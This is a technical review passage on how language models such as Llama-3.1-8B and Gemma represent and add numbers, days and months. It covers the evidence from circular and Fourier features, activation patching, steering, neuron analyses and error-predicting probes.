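*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. The paper then tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", and counted the highest-scoring day or month as the model's answer.

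| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 has both circles but can't do either task. It does about as well as guessing, which would get about 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right. Llama 3 8B also has both circles. It is nearly perfect on months but gets only 59% of weekday questions right.

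Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the token for the starting day or month, they moved the activation to another position on the circle and set everything else to its average. In early layers, this changed the scores of the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. The model therefore uses the position on the circle to identify the starting day or month. But any arrangement with a separate point for each day or month could serve that purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that the model adds by rotating around the circle.

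The evidence for rotation comes from the last token of the question. In layer 25 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues subtracted everything a linear regression could predict from the starting day alone or the number of days alone. The answers formed a clear circle in the remainder. They suggest that the models may use an algorithm like the Clock or the Pizza, but they did not intervene on that circle to test this.

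Their results for months in Llama 3 8B are more complicated. Besides a circle of period 12, the regression needed a term for whether the answer is odd or even and separate terms for each value of the sum before the model reduces it to a month. The evidence that the circle has period 12 is also ambiguous. The sums in these 144 questions run from 2 to 24, and over that range a wave of period 12 has a correlation of about 0.88 with a well-aligned wave of period 10. A regression on the period-12 wave would therefore pick up much of a period-10 wave.

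### August and six at the last token

Feucht and colleagues traced the computation in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about every starting month with offsets from 1 to 24, and ran similar tests on weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums.

The model's answers alone are evidence against rotation. The model was right every time when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when they added up to more. If it were rotating around a circle, the step from December to January would be like any other step, so passing the end of the year shouldn't affect accuracy.

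Feucht and colleagues first patched whole vectors to find where the model combines the two inputs. The offset reaches the last token at around layer 15 (of 32, counting from 0). The starting day or month follows, and the answer is present at that token by layer 18. They then used distributed alignment search to look for smaller subspaces just before and just after the MLP in layer 18. The table shows interchange accuracy on held-out pairs. For plain sums, the start and the offset are the two numbers being added.

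| Task | Start, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Before the MLP, swapping "August" for "October" in the right eight directions changes the answer as it should. After the MLP, interchange accuracy for the starting month is about 80 points lower. By then the model has combined the month with the offset, so changing the month has little effect. The same MLP therefore does much of the computation in all the tasks.

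Plain sums fit this picture less well, since the search could not cleanly separate the two numbers even before the MLP. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has already partly combined them by that point. They trained and tested these subspaces only on questions the model answers correctly, so the table can't show what happens when the model makes a mistake.

### Fourteen comes before February

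If the model rotated around the circle of months, that circle should be present where it computes the answer. Feucht and colleagues looked for it with the method of Engels and colleagues, which searches the five directions along which activations vary most. They found the circle across the layers at the token for the starting month. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer can already be swapped after layer 18. This is weak evidence against rotation by itself, because the method would miss a circle outside those five directions.

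Patching between tasks is a stronger test. Feucht and colleagues took the state after "6+8=" at layer 18 and patched it into questions about months. If the model treats these questions as sums, it should answer "February" regardless of the original question. These patches worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time. In the months task, the patched model output a month rather than "14", so its later layers can take a number from ordinary addition and convert it to a month.

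They also patched in the other direction, from month prompts into unrelated sums. For example, after they patched in the state from "six months after August", the model should print 14 (6 + 8). The model printed the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the patch never made a month more likely. The extra 100 may arise because sums of months are always small, so the model doesn't have to represent the hundreds digit.

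This second experiment is the most direct evidence against rotation. Two months after January and fourteen months after January are both March, so they are the same point on a circle of period 12. But the layer 18 state for the first made the model print 3, and the state for the second made it print 15. The state therefore contains the full sum, which a position among twelve months could not provide.

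The evidence for weekdays is messier. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into sums, the results were consistently 4 higher than they expected, as if Monday were number 5. In another experiment, counting from Saturday as 0 worked best. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Steering with circles learned from sums

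Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model represents the sum with Fourier features. They trained probes on plain sums only, for every period up to 150, and found reliable signals at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used these probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours.

For example, four months after March is July, because 3 + 4 = 7. To make the model answer "June", they had to change the 7 to a 6 on each circle:

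| Period | Position of 7 | Position of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 252° | 216° |
| 20 | 126° | 108° |
| 50 | 50.4° | 43.2° |

If the activation is at distance *r* from the centre of the circle of period *T*, and *n*′ is the target sum, the new sine and cosine coordinates are

$$\left(\alpha\, r \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \ \alpha\, r \cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right).$$

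A scaling factor α of 1 would keep the circle at its natural size. Averaged over all questions, steering moved probability to the intended month, even though none of the probes was trained on questions about months. This is good evidence that the model uses the same number features for months as for sums.

However, Feucht and colleagues used α = 10, so they pushed the activations ten times as far from the centre as the model does. Even then, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire's post calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

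The patches between tasks did not need such magnification, because they inserted values from real runs of the model. This may be because a probe finds directions from which the sum is easy to read, and these only partly overlap with the directions that later layers use. The result also depends on the model. Juan and colleagues found that Fourier steering worked in about half of their attempts in Llama-3.1-8B but almost never in Gemma4-12B-it.

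### The 28 neurons

Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose vectors point largely into the causal subspace for the answer to plain sums. They set the cutoff by eye and found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. The same search for months found 16 neurons, all among the 28.

The activation of each of these neurons rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and its vector points into the circle of the same period. When the model computes four hours after 18:00, the vectors of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points roughly to the position of 22 on the period-5 circle. The neurons of each other period do the same on their own circle.

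Each Llama neuron multiplies two signals, which gives it a way to combine the inputs. In one period-5 neuron, the first signal is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Six hours after 15:00 meets both conditions. Of the 28 neurons, 17 split the inputs this way for hours, but none do for plain sums, where both signals depend on both numbers. The Clock algorithm also needs such products, but the activation patterns alone aren't enough to show that the neurons implement it.

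The next table gives the model's accuracy when Feucht and colleagues changed this one MLP, with offsets limited to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

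The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks. The model still gets half of the hours problems right without them, and attention and the other MLPs remained intact throughout, so the neurons are only part of the mechanism. When only these 28 were left in the MLP, most of the new errors on plain sums involved two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think their cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods, which would help most with large sums.

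Accuracy also depends heavily on wording. The model got 81% of months right with the standard question, 51% when the question was about a birthday, and 19% when it was about a pregnancy. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy for all three wordings, so finding that a model uses these neurons doesn't tell us how accurate its answers will be.

### Conspicuous structure that the model doesn't use

Llama-3.1-8B adds months using features other than the period-12 circle visible in its activations, so looking at the activations alone could mislead. The circle does affect the answer, because it helps identify the starting month. But it may exist for reasons unrelated to calculation. Feucht and colleagues cite work that traces such shapes to statistical patterns in text.

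In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the model does not need the structure at all. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences in which the gap between two months determines the answer. If one event runs from January to March and another of the same length starts in May, the second must end in July. The model has to find the gap between January and March, but not the gaps between the other pairs of months.

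Arora and colleagues separated the last token's activation into parts that depend on one month, on a particular pair of months, or on all three months. Each of the three pair components was strongly organised by the gap between its two months, but control experiments suggest that this kind of organisation can arise simply because the months appear together in the text. Removing the component for January and March at around layer 15 sharply lowered accuracy, while removing either of the other two barely changed it. The component that depends on all three months became organised by the answer at layers 17 to 18, about where Feucht and colleagues locate the addition. But Arora and colleagues used a Fourier transform based on a cycle of twelve, which isn't designed to detect a base-10 sum.

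A circle can also suggest more continuity than the model has. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very late on Monday" shift Mistral 7B's representation towards Tuesday, as if the circle of weekdays tracked time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as an irrelevant phrase like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they pushed the representation from one day towards the next, the model's predicted hour hardly changed. They conclude that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

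*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that activations and output probabilities both form circles for addition questions about weekdays and months, and that distances on one circle approximately match distances on the other. Gupta and colleagues note that this work steers the model at layer 28, close to the output. By then, Llama-3.1-8B has already converted its sum to a day or month, so a circle there is compatible with base-10 addition ten layers earlier.

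### Correct sums behind wrong months

When Llama-3.1-8B names the wrong month, it has often computed the right sum. For example, it gets the month twenty months after October wrong. The answer is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, which is six more than two full years. But when Feucht and colleagues patched the model's state at layer 18 into a plain addition prompt, it printed 30. Across all the months questions the model got wrong, patching produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

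The patch sometimes fails for other reasons, so the remaining 37% are not necessarily wrong sums. Its success rate across all months questions was also only a little over 60%, so these results don't suggest that the model's sums are less accurate when it goes on to name the wrong month.

Most of the trouble seems to come later, when the model converts the sum to a month. Its accuracy depends strongly on how many times it has to subtract 12:

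| Sum | Accuracy on months |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 | 100% |
| 13 to 24 | 68% |
| 25 to 36 | 31% |

Patches from plain sums into months questions also became less reliable as the sum grew, and the errors closely matched those the model makes on its own. So the later layers convert larger sums to months less reliably even when the sum comes from ordinary addition. The model also does poorly on questions that ask for a remainder directly, such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?"

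A researcher who found the addition mechanism, checked that it works, and predicted correct answers would therefore be wrong about many of the larger sums. To predict the printed month, the researcher would also need to know whether the model will convert the sum to the right month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the later layers turn 14 into February, although this step probably causes most of these errors. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), fine-tuning that reshaped the number circles at layer 18 raised accuracy on a months task from 36% to 73%, so it may be possible to improve the conversion.

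Feucht and colleagues studied only one model in detail, so Mistral 7B may still rotate around its circle of weekdays, as Engels and colleagues suggested. Feucht and colleagues also tested only questions that add forwards, so Llama-3.1-8B may use a different method to find the month four months before July, or to count the months from July to September.

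## Number geometry whose causal role differs between models and layers

Both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma4-12B-it have Fourier circles for numbers, but moving a number along them often changes the answer in Llama and almost never does in Gemma. In Gemma, Juan and colleagues found that numbers were barely separated by last digit at layer 34, were in circular order at layer 35 and formed a clear circle by layer 38. The result also starts to be well decoded by linear probes at around layer 35. The two models would therefore look alike to researchers who used only spectra or probes, and the difference appears only when they intervene.

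### How much of the causal subspace is Fourier

Juan and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to find a causal subspace for the answer in each model. They then asked how much of its effect comes from the directions closest to the Fourier features. Let the columns of *R* be perpendicular unit vectors that span the causal subspace, and let *F* do the same for the Fourier features. A singular value decomposition pairs up the directions of the two subspaces:

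$$F^\top R = U\,\Sigma\,V^\top, \qquad q_i = R\,v_i.$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th column of *V*. Of the directions in the causal subspace, *q*<sub>1</sub> makes the smallest angle with the Fourier subspace, *q*<sub>2</sub> makes the smallest angle among those perpendicular to *q*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. The diagonal entries of Σ are the cosines of these angles, and the average of their squares measures alignment. This average is 100% if the causal subspace contains all the Fourier features and 0% if the two subspaces are perpendicular.

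To measure recovery, they patched along only some of the directions and divided the resulting interchange accuracy by the accuracy from patching along all of them. They also tried to steer each model directly to a chosen number by changing its position on the circles.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma4-12B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the causal subspace | 16 | 22 |
| Alignment of the 11 most Fourier-like directions | 13.1% | 2.6% |
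| Recovery with those 11 | 84% | 23% |
| Recovery with the rest | little | 7% |
| Fourier steering makes the chosen number the top prediction | 52% | about 5% |

Llama's average squared cosine of 13.1% corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees, so even in Llama the causal directions are far from identical to the Fourier features. Random subspaces of the same sizes would align by about 0.4% in Llama and 0.6% in Gemma, so both models are above chance, Llama by much more. The large angle may be why Feucht and colleagues had to magnify their steering in Llama.

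The recovery scores probably exaggerate the contrast between Llama and Gemma. Eleven directions are more than two thirds of Llama's subspace but only half of Gemma's, so 11 random directions would probably also recover more in Llama. The comparison within Gemma doesn't have this problem, because both halves have 11 directions. The more Fourier-like half recovers more than the other, but together they recover far more than the sum of their separate scores.

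The steering results don't depend on the size of the subspace. In Gemma, steering failed at every layer and prompt position that Juan and colleagues tried, so a poor choice of layer or position probably doesn't explain the failure.

### Directions that act one digit later

Gemma prints a two-digit answer in two steps, and part of its causal subspace has almost no effect until the second step. To find this part, Juan and colleagues separated the directions that directly affect the output layer's choice between digits from those that don't.

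The model gives the highest score to the digit whose output vector best matches its final vector, so its choice depends on how the ten output vectors differ from their average. These ten differences add up to zero, so they span nine dimensions. The researchers rotated the basis of the 22-dimensional causal subspace so that the directions overlapping with these nine dimensions came first. The first nine are readout directions, and the other 13 are latent directions, which have no overlap with the differences between the digits' output vectors.

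The 13 latent directions still encode the number. After aligning them across four tasks (addition and subtraction, in text and in images), the researchers could use a number's position in one task to identify it among 20 unseen numbers in another 75.5% of the time. Chance was 5%, and 13 random directions that were also invisible to the output layer reached 38.3%. But patching the latent directions alone produced the complete target answer in only 3.2% to 6.4% of cases. When the target began with a different digit, patching the readout directions gave that digit a probability of 94.7%, versus 14.0% for the latent directions.

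The way the researchers chose the directions did not guarantee this weak effect. They patched at layer 43 of 48, so the remaining layers could have moved the number into the readout directions before the model printed its first digit, but those layers mostly did not.

To find out what the latent directions do, Juan and colleagues combined parts of two numbers. Let *h* be the activation for the original problem, *h*<sub>52</sub> and *h*<sub>57</sub> the activations for problems with those answers, and Π<sub>*D*</sub> and Π<sub>*L*</sub> the projections onto the readout and latent directions. The patched activation is

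$$h' = h + \Pi_D\,(h_{52} - h) + \Pi_L\,(h_{57} - h).$$

Both numbers begin with 5, so the two parts match on the first digit, which the model is about to print, but differ on the next. When both parts came from the same number, the model printed that number 79.9% of the time. When the latent part came from the second number, as in the formula, the model printed the second number 69.2% of the time and the first only 3.7%. The probability of the shared first digit hardly changed (0.963 and 0.965).

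In a further test, they gave the model the correct first digit and let it continue without another patch. The top-scoring second digit came from the number in the latent directions in 77.6% of cases. The earlier patch could still affect this digit because a language model stores values computed at earlier positions and uses them in attention when it generates the next token. At this second step, the patch's effect on the readout directions was nearly unrelated to the normal difference between the two numbers at layer 44 (a cosine of 0.11), but closely resembled it by layer 45 (0.72).

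An experimenter who checked only the first digit would have concluded that the model hardly uses the latent directions. More generally, a patch or ablation that leaves the next token unchanged may still affect a later one, so experimenters need to check later tokens before concluding that a representation is unused.

Juan and colleagues cautiously interpret the arrangement of numbers in Gemma's latent directions as a record of the number the model is about to print, however it arrived at that number. A similar arrangement appeared in the same directions when they asked Gemma only to repeat a number, such as 43, so the directions do not explain how Gemma adds.

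The experiment also tested only answers up to 99, so it shows that Gemma has one further digit ready. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) probed for the digits of three-digit results in models that print one digit at a time. While Gemma and Mistral models were generating the first digit, the probes read the last digit with less than 24% accuracy at every layer, but read the middle digit notably better. Such models may therefore compute only one digit ahead, in which case they would start printing a longer answer before it was complete.

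### Delayed use in other models and tasks

Juan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Ministral-3-14B, a Mistral model that also outputs numbers digit by digit. Its causal subspace had 32 dimensions, nine readout and 23 latent. Swapping the number in the latent directions lowered the probability of the shared first digit only from 0.979 to 0.971. The second digit matched that of the new number in 38.9% of cases.

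This is about half the rate in Gemma, but the whole subspace has less control in Ministral. Even when both parts came from the same number, the second digit was right only 38.9% of the time, so the swap worked as well as an ordinary patch. The replication is good evidence that delayed use isn't unique to Gemma. But it didn't repeat the Fourier comparison, so it doesn't help explain why Llama and Gemma differ.

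Models also differ in when they use information in ordinary text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked models to complete rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a linear probe at the line break could predict the rhyme word the model would print about eight tokens later. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet that called for a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions (confidence interval 48% to 78%), but had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

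Those two models instead relied on the last word of the first line, where patching worked well throughout. Gemma-3-27B relied on that word in early layers and switched to the line break at around layer 30. Replacing the outputs of five attention heads at the line break reproduced about three quarters of the full patch's effect. Probes could decode the rhyme at the line break in all three models, with varying signal strength, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there.

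Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a representation of a future word counts as planning only if it both causes the model to output that word later and shapes the text leading up to it. In Qwen3-14B, internal features for "accountant" raise the probability of "an" over "a" before the model outputs the noun, which meets both conditions. Gemma's latent directions meet the first condition because they determine a later digit, but they have little influence on the digit before it, so by this definition they are closer to stored information than to a plan.

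### Why Llama and Gemma might differ

Several differences between the two models could explain the contrast in Fourier steering, the most important probably being how they split numbers into tokens. Llama-3.1-8B produces a sum such as 52 as a single token, while Gemma's first token is only the 5. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models with multi-digit and single-digit tokens therefore learn fundamentally different arithmetic tasks.

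This could affect the Fourier results directly. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit of a sum, which Gemma doesn't produce until its second step. The scoring is also stricter for Gemma, because a successful patch must produce the whole number, which takes two tokens in Gemma and one in Llama. A patch that set each of Gemma's two digits correctly half the time, independently, would succeed on only 25% of the numbers.

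Gemma4-12B-it is also instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests, while the Llama model appears to be the base version. Gemma accepts images as well as text, whereas the Llama model handles only text. Gemma's prompts used a chat format, in which the patched position comes six tokens after the equals sign. The appendix with the Fourier comparison doesn't specify the prompts or the layer for Llama, so the interventions may also have targeted different stages of the computation.

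Juan and colleagues attribute the result to a more distributed representation of numbers in "modern multimodal models." But they compared only one text-only model with one multimodal model, which can't separate this explanation from the others. Gemma is also the larger model, but a single comparison can't show an effect of size either. Running the same tests on base and instruction-tuned Llama models of several sizes would at least remove the difference in tokens.

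The comparison shows that a causal role found for Fourier features in one model can't be assumed in another without testing. A researcher who knew only the Llama result and saw the period-10 circle in Gemma would have expected steering to work there too.

### A logarithmic scale that models may not use

A second kind of number geometry encodes a number's size rather than its remainders, and its causal role seems to vary between layers of the same model. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether models represent quantities on a logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The idea comes from Weber's law in human perception, which says that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the quantities. Someone who can just distinguish 10 from 12, for example, can just distinguish 100 from 120.

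Cacioli registered the hypotheses in advance for two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and later added Qwen-2.5-7B. The models read sentences containing numbers, durations or distances. Cacioli measured how far apart the activations for each pair of quantities were and compared the results with the differences between the quantities themselves on linear and logarithmic scales.

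In both original models, the logarithmic scale fitted better than the ordinary one in all three domains and at all 16 later layers. For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation with the model's distances peaked at 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the ordinary one. The logarithmic scale also fitted better in Qwen, which was tested only on numbers.

This result is compatible with the evidence for Fourier features, because the choice of test numbers hides the small circles. The 17 numbers range from 10 to 1,000, and every one except the number 15 ends in 0, so those 16 share a single position on the circle of period 10. That leaves little to observe except differences in size.

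To test behaviour, Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger, using expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50% on average.

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in mixed wording | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Numbers in digits | 99.9% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Durations | 47.9% | 47.1% | not tested |
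| Distances | 49.7% | 50.0% | not tested |

Llama's accuracy on numbers in mixed wording rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 5% greater to 89.2% when it was three times as great. The ratio between the quantities predicted Llama's accuracy better than the difference did, as Weber's law requires, but the difference was the better predictor for Mistral. Llama on numbers was therefore the only one of the six model and domain combinations in the original plan whose behaviour matched the geometry. Qwen's answers to number questions also followed the ratio.

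The failures are harder to interpret than the successes because the questions about durations and distances mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days". A model could fail them because it can't convert units. The original plan called for a single-unit version if the model's representations depended on the unit. They did, but Cacioli did not run that version. Patching in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) suggests that the difference in the numbers and the difference in the units each influence a model's comparisons, which makes it more plausible that the failures come from unit conversion.

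Mistral favoured one answer position on digits regardless of the numbers, which Cacioli takes as a sign that it can't use its number geometry for comparisons. But it got 74.8% right on the harder wording, so it must have some access to the size of numbers. The question format may have caused the position bias.

### Early and late layers

Cacioli also tested whether the logarithmic scale affects comparisons. Cacioli used a linear probe to find the direction in a given layer's activations along which the logarithm of a number increases, then shifted the activations along this direction and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. Cacioli compared this change with the change from shifts along random directions.

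| | Earlier layer | Layer with the strongest geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4.07 times the random effect (layer 5) | 1.22 times (layer 23) |
| Mistral | 2.85 times (layer 13) | 2.29 times (layer 22) |

In Llama, the direction had a specific effect at layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, but little where the pattern was strongest. Even at layer 5, the average change was only 2.8 percentage points. The contrast is much weaker in Mistral. The size of the effect at Llama's layer 23 is uncertain because the paper reports 0.1 percentage points in a table and 1.1 in the text.

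The probe is another weakness because it was fitted to only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions. It therefore fitted them perfectly at every layer, as many other directions would have. Cacioli checked that the main direction of variation among the numbers also follows their logarithm, but tested only one direction per layer. Late layers could use a number's size through several directions at once, as Gemma does when it adds.

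Timing could also explain the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the inputs to a sum have reached the last token by about layer 18. If Cacioli made the changes at the numbers' positions, a change at layer 23 might have come after the relevant information had already moved to the last token. And because the answer was a single letter, the test could not detect an effect on later tokens, such as the one in Gemma. Cacioli suggests that the late geometry may help the model predict how a text about quantities continues. The experiment is therefore good evidence that strong geometry at a layer doesn't guarantee an effect on the task being tested, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use that geometry at all.

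### Similar shapes, different directions

Even within one model, two tasks can share the geometry of numbers without sharing the directions that control the answer. Juan and colleagues trained causal subspaces in Gemma separately on text and image problems, then tested each subspace on the other kind of input. For the same operation, transfer averaged 53.2%, where 0% matches a random subspace and 100% matches the subspace trained on that input.

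Rotating the patch raised the score to 71.8%, and then rescaling it by a single factor raised the score to 91.4%. A random rotation failed completely. The representations of numbers therefore have nearly the same arrangement in both cases, but they point in partly different directions and lie closer together for images. A similarity measure that ignores rotation and scale would not detect this difference, even though the difference reduces an unadjusted patch's effect by almost half.

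Comparisons between models face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 800 questions. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity measure that ignores rotation and scale. If *X* and *Y* hold the activations of two models on the same questions, one question per row and with the average subtracted, then

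$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 when the two sets of activations have the same shape.

Models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because few correct algorithms exist for arithmetic, but they proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it. The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms that compute the same sum, and both use circular embeddings. Untrained models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score can reflect shared architecture rather than learning.

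They also found that similarity fell from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 in later ones, and concluded that the models process their inputs alike but reason differently. That drop is hard to reconcile with the similarity of 0.917 that the same paper reports in deep layers. Even if the drop is real, it would not show that the models reason differently, because models with different vocabularies need different final activations to output the same answer.

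Usama and Chang's causal test is narrower than their conclusion suggests. A probe trained on one model to detect whether its answer would be correct was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome. Removing the directions that such probes use changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another, so the models share some information that has little effect on their answers. But Usama and Chang did not trace how any two models reach an answer, so they have not shown that models with matching geometry use different mechanisms. The small modular-addition networks remain the clearest demonstration of that.

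## Predicting wrong answers from internal states

A single model can produce thousands of right and wrong answers to compare. If internal structure matters for accuracy, the model's states should differ between the problems it gets right and those it gets wrong. The difference could arise when the model reads the numbers, computes the result or outputs the answer.

### A probe built from sines and cosines

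*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tests how precisely an embedding identifies its number. The paper covers Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion weights, all of which have one token, and therefore only one embedding, for each integer from 0 to 999. An ordinary classifier learns separate weights for each number, so it can't recognize a number missing from its training data.

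Their sinusoidal probe gets around this by deriving each number's weights from fixed waves. Let *x* be an embedding and *s*(*n*) a fixed list of sines and cosines of *n* at many frequencies. The probe's score for *n* is

$$\text{score}(n) = \big(W_{\text{out}}\, s(n)\big)^\top \big(W_{\text{in}}\, x\big).$$

*W*<sub>in</sub> compresses the embedding to 100 values, and *W*<sub>out</sub> turns the waves for *n* into another 100. The probe learns both matrices, compares the two sets of values to score each *n*, and picks the number with the highest score. A probe trained without 42 can still recognize it, because *s*(42) follows from the formula, but only if the embedding of 42 fits the same pattern as the embeddings of other numbers.

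Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probe only on numbers it had not seen, and it had to choose from all 1,000 numbers. It was nearly perfect on almost every model and did better than probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic scale or binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on real embeddings in shuffled order, so its success depends on real structure in the embeddings.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings hardly resemble waves and the probe did poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model can therefore add and subtract very accurately without wave-like embeddings, although its later layers may still convert numbers to waves.

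### Errors on misread numbers

If imprecise embeddings cause errors, wrong answers should often involve numbers that the probe misreads. The table shows each model's error rate and the share of its errors that involved at least one such number.

| Model | Additions wrong | Share with a misread number | Subtractions wrong | Share with a misread number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
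| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

Kadlčík and colleagues say that the precision of the embeddings explains "a large portion" of arithmetic errors. The table supports this for OLMo 2 at most, and even there the shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many correct answers also involve misread numbers. For example, if the probe misread 10% of numbers, 19% of all two-number sums would include at least one misread number by chance.

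We can estimate this baseline for Llama 3 1B, where the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, so only 4 could appear in them. It appears in 0.4% of the problems but, according to the table, in 4.6% of the errors. Three of the four numbers can occur in subtraction, and they appear in 0.6% of problems and 0.4% of errors. The link between misread numbers and wrong answers is therefore strong for addition and absent for subtraction, but the addition result depends on a single number that may be difficult for other reasons.

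Kadlčík and colleagues then kept the probe fixed and adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers until the probe could read them. Llama 3 1B's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions that had one of these numbers as an input or answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This is some evidence that a closer fit to the pattern improves accuracy, but most of the errors remained. Kadlčík and colleagues describe the experiment's scale as anecdotal. A comparison with equally large changes in other directions would make the result more convincing.

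### Right results that disappear in later layers

A second paper by most of the same researchers moved from the embeddings to the layers above them. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Language models learn universal representations of numbers and here's why you should care*, first compared eight models from the same three families. Number embeddings were arranged more similarly across models than those of other tokens, and the 63 strongest Fourier frequencies were the same in every model. These families include OLMo 2 1B, which gets 22% of sums wrong, and Phi 4 15B, which gets almost none wrong, so the shared frequencies can't explain why some models add better.

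The representation also changes little from layer to layer. In three models, a sinusoidal probe trained on all layers but one decoded 95% to 100% of the numbers in the layer left out, except when that layer was the first or last. This lets researchers follow a result through the network.

The experiment covered all four basic operations in Llama 3.2 3B. The probe was much better at reading the model's answer when that answer was right than when it was wrong, so a poor fit to the sinusoidal pattern is associated with errors. The probe's estimate generally moved closer to the right result from layer to layer, but some layers replaced a right result with a wrong one. The probe found the right result in at least one layer for 56.8% of the model's subtraction errors, 26.3% of its multiplication errors and 94.4% of its division errors.

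These percentages probably overstate how often the model represented the correct answer internally. A result counts if the probe finds it in any of the model's 28 layers, which gives the probe many chances to hit the right number. Counting how often it also hits another plausible number would show how much of the effect is chance. According to the appendix, the probe also found very few correct results in the lower layers, which include some of the most suspect ones.

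Štefánik and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing, one at a time, the three layers that most often turned a correct result into a wrong one. In division, each removal reduced errors by 27% to 64%. In multiplication, only one of the three removals helped, raising accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. The probe can therefore help find harmful layers, but not reliably.

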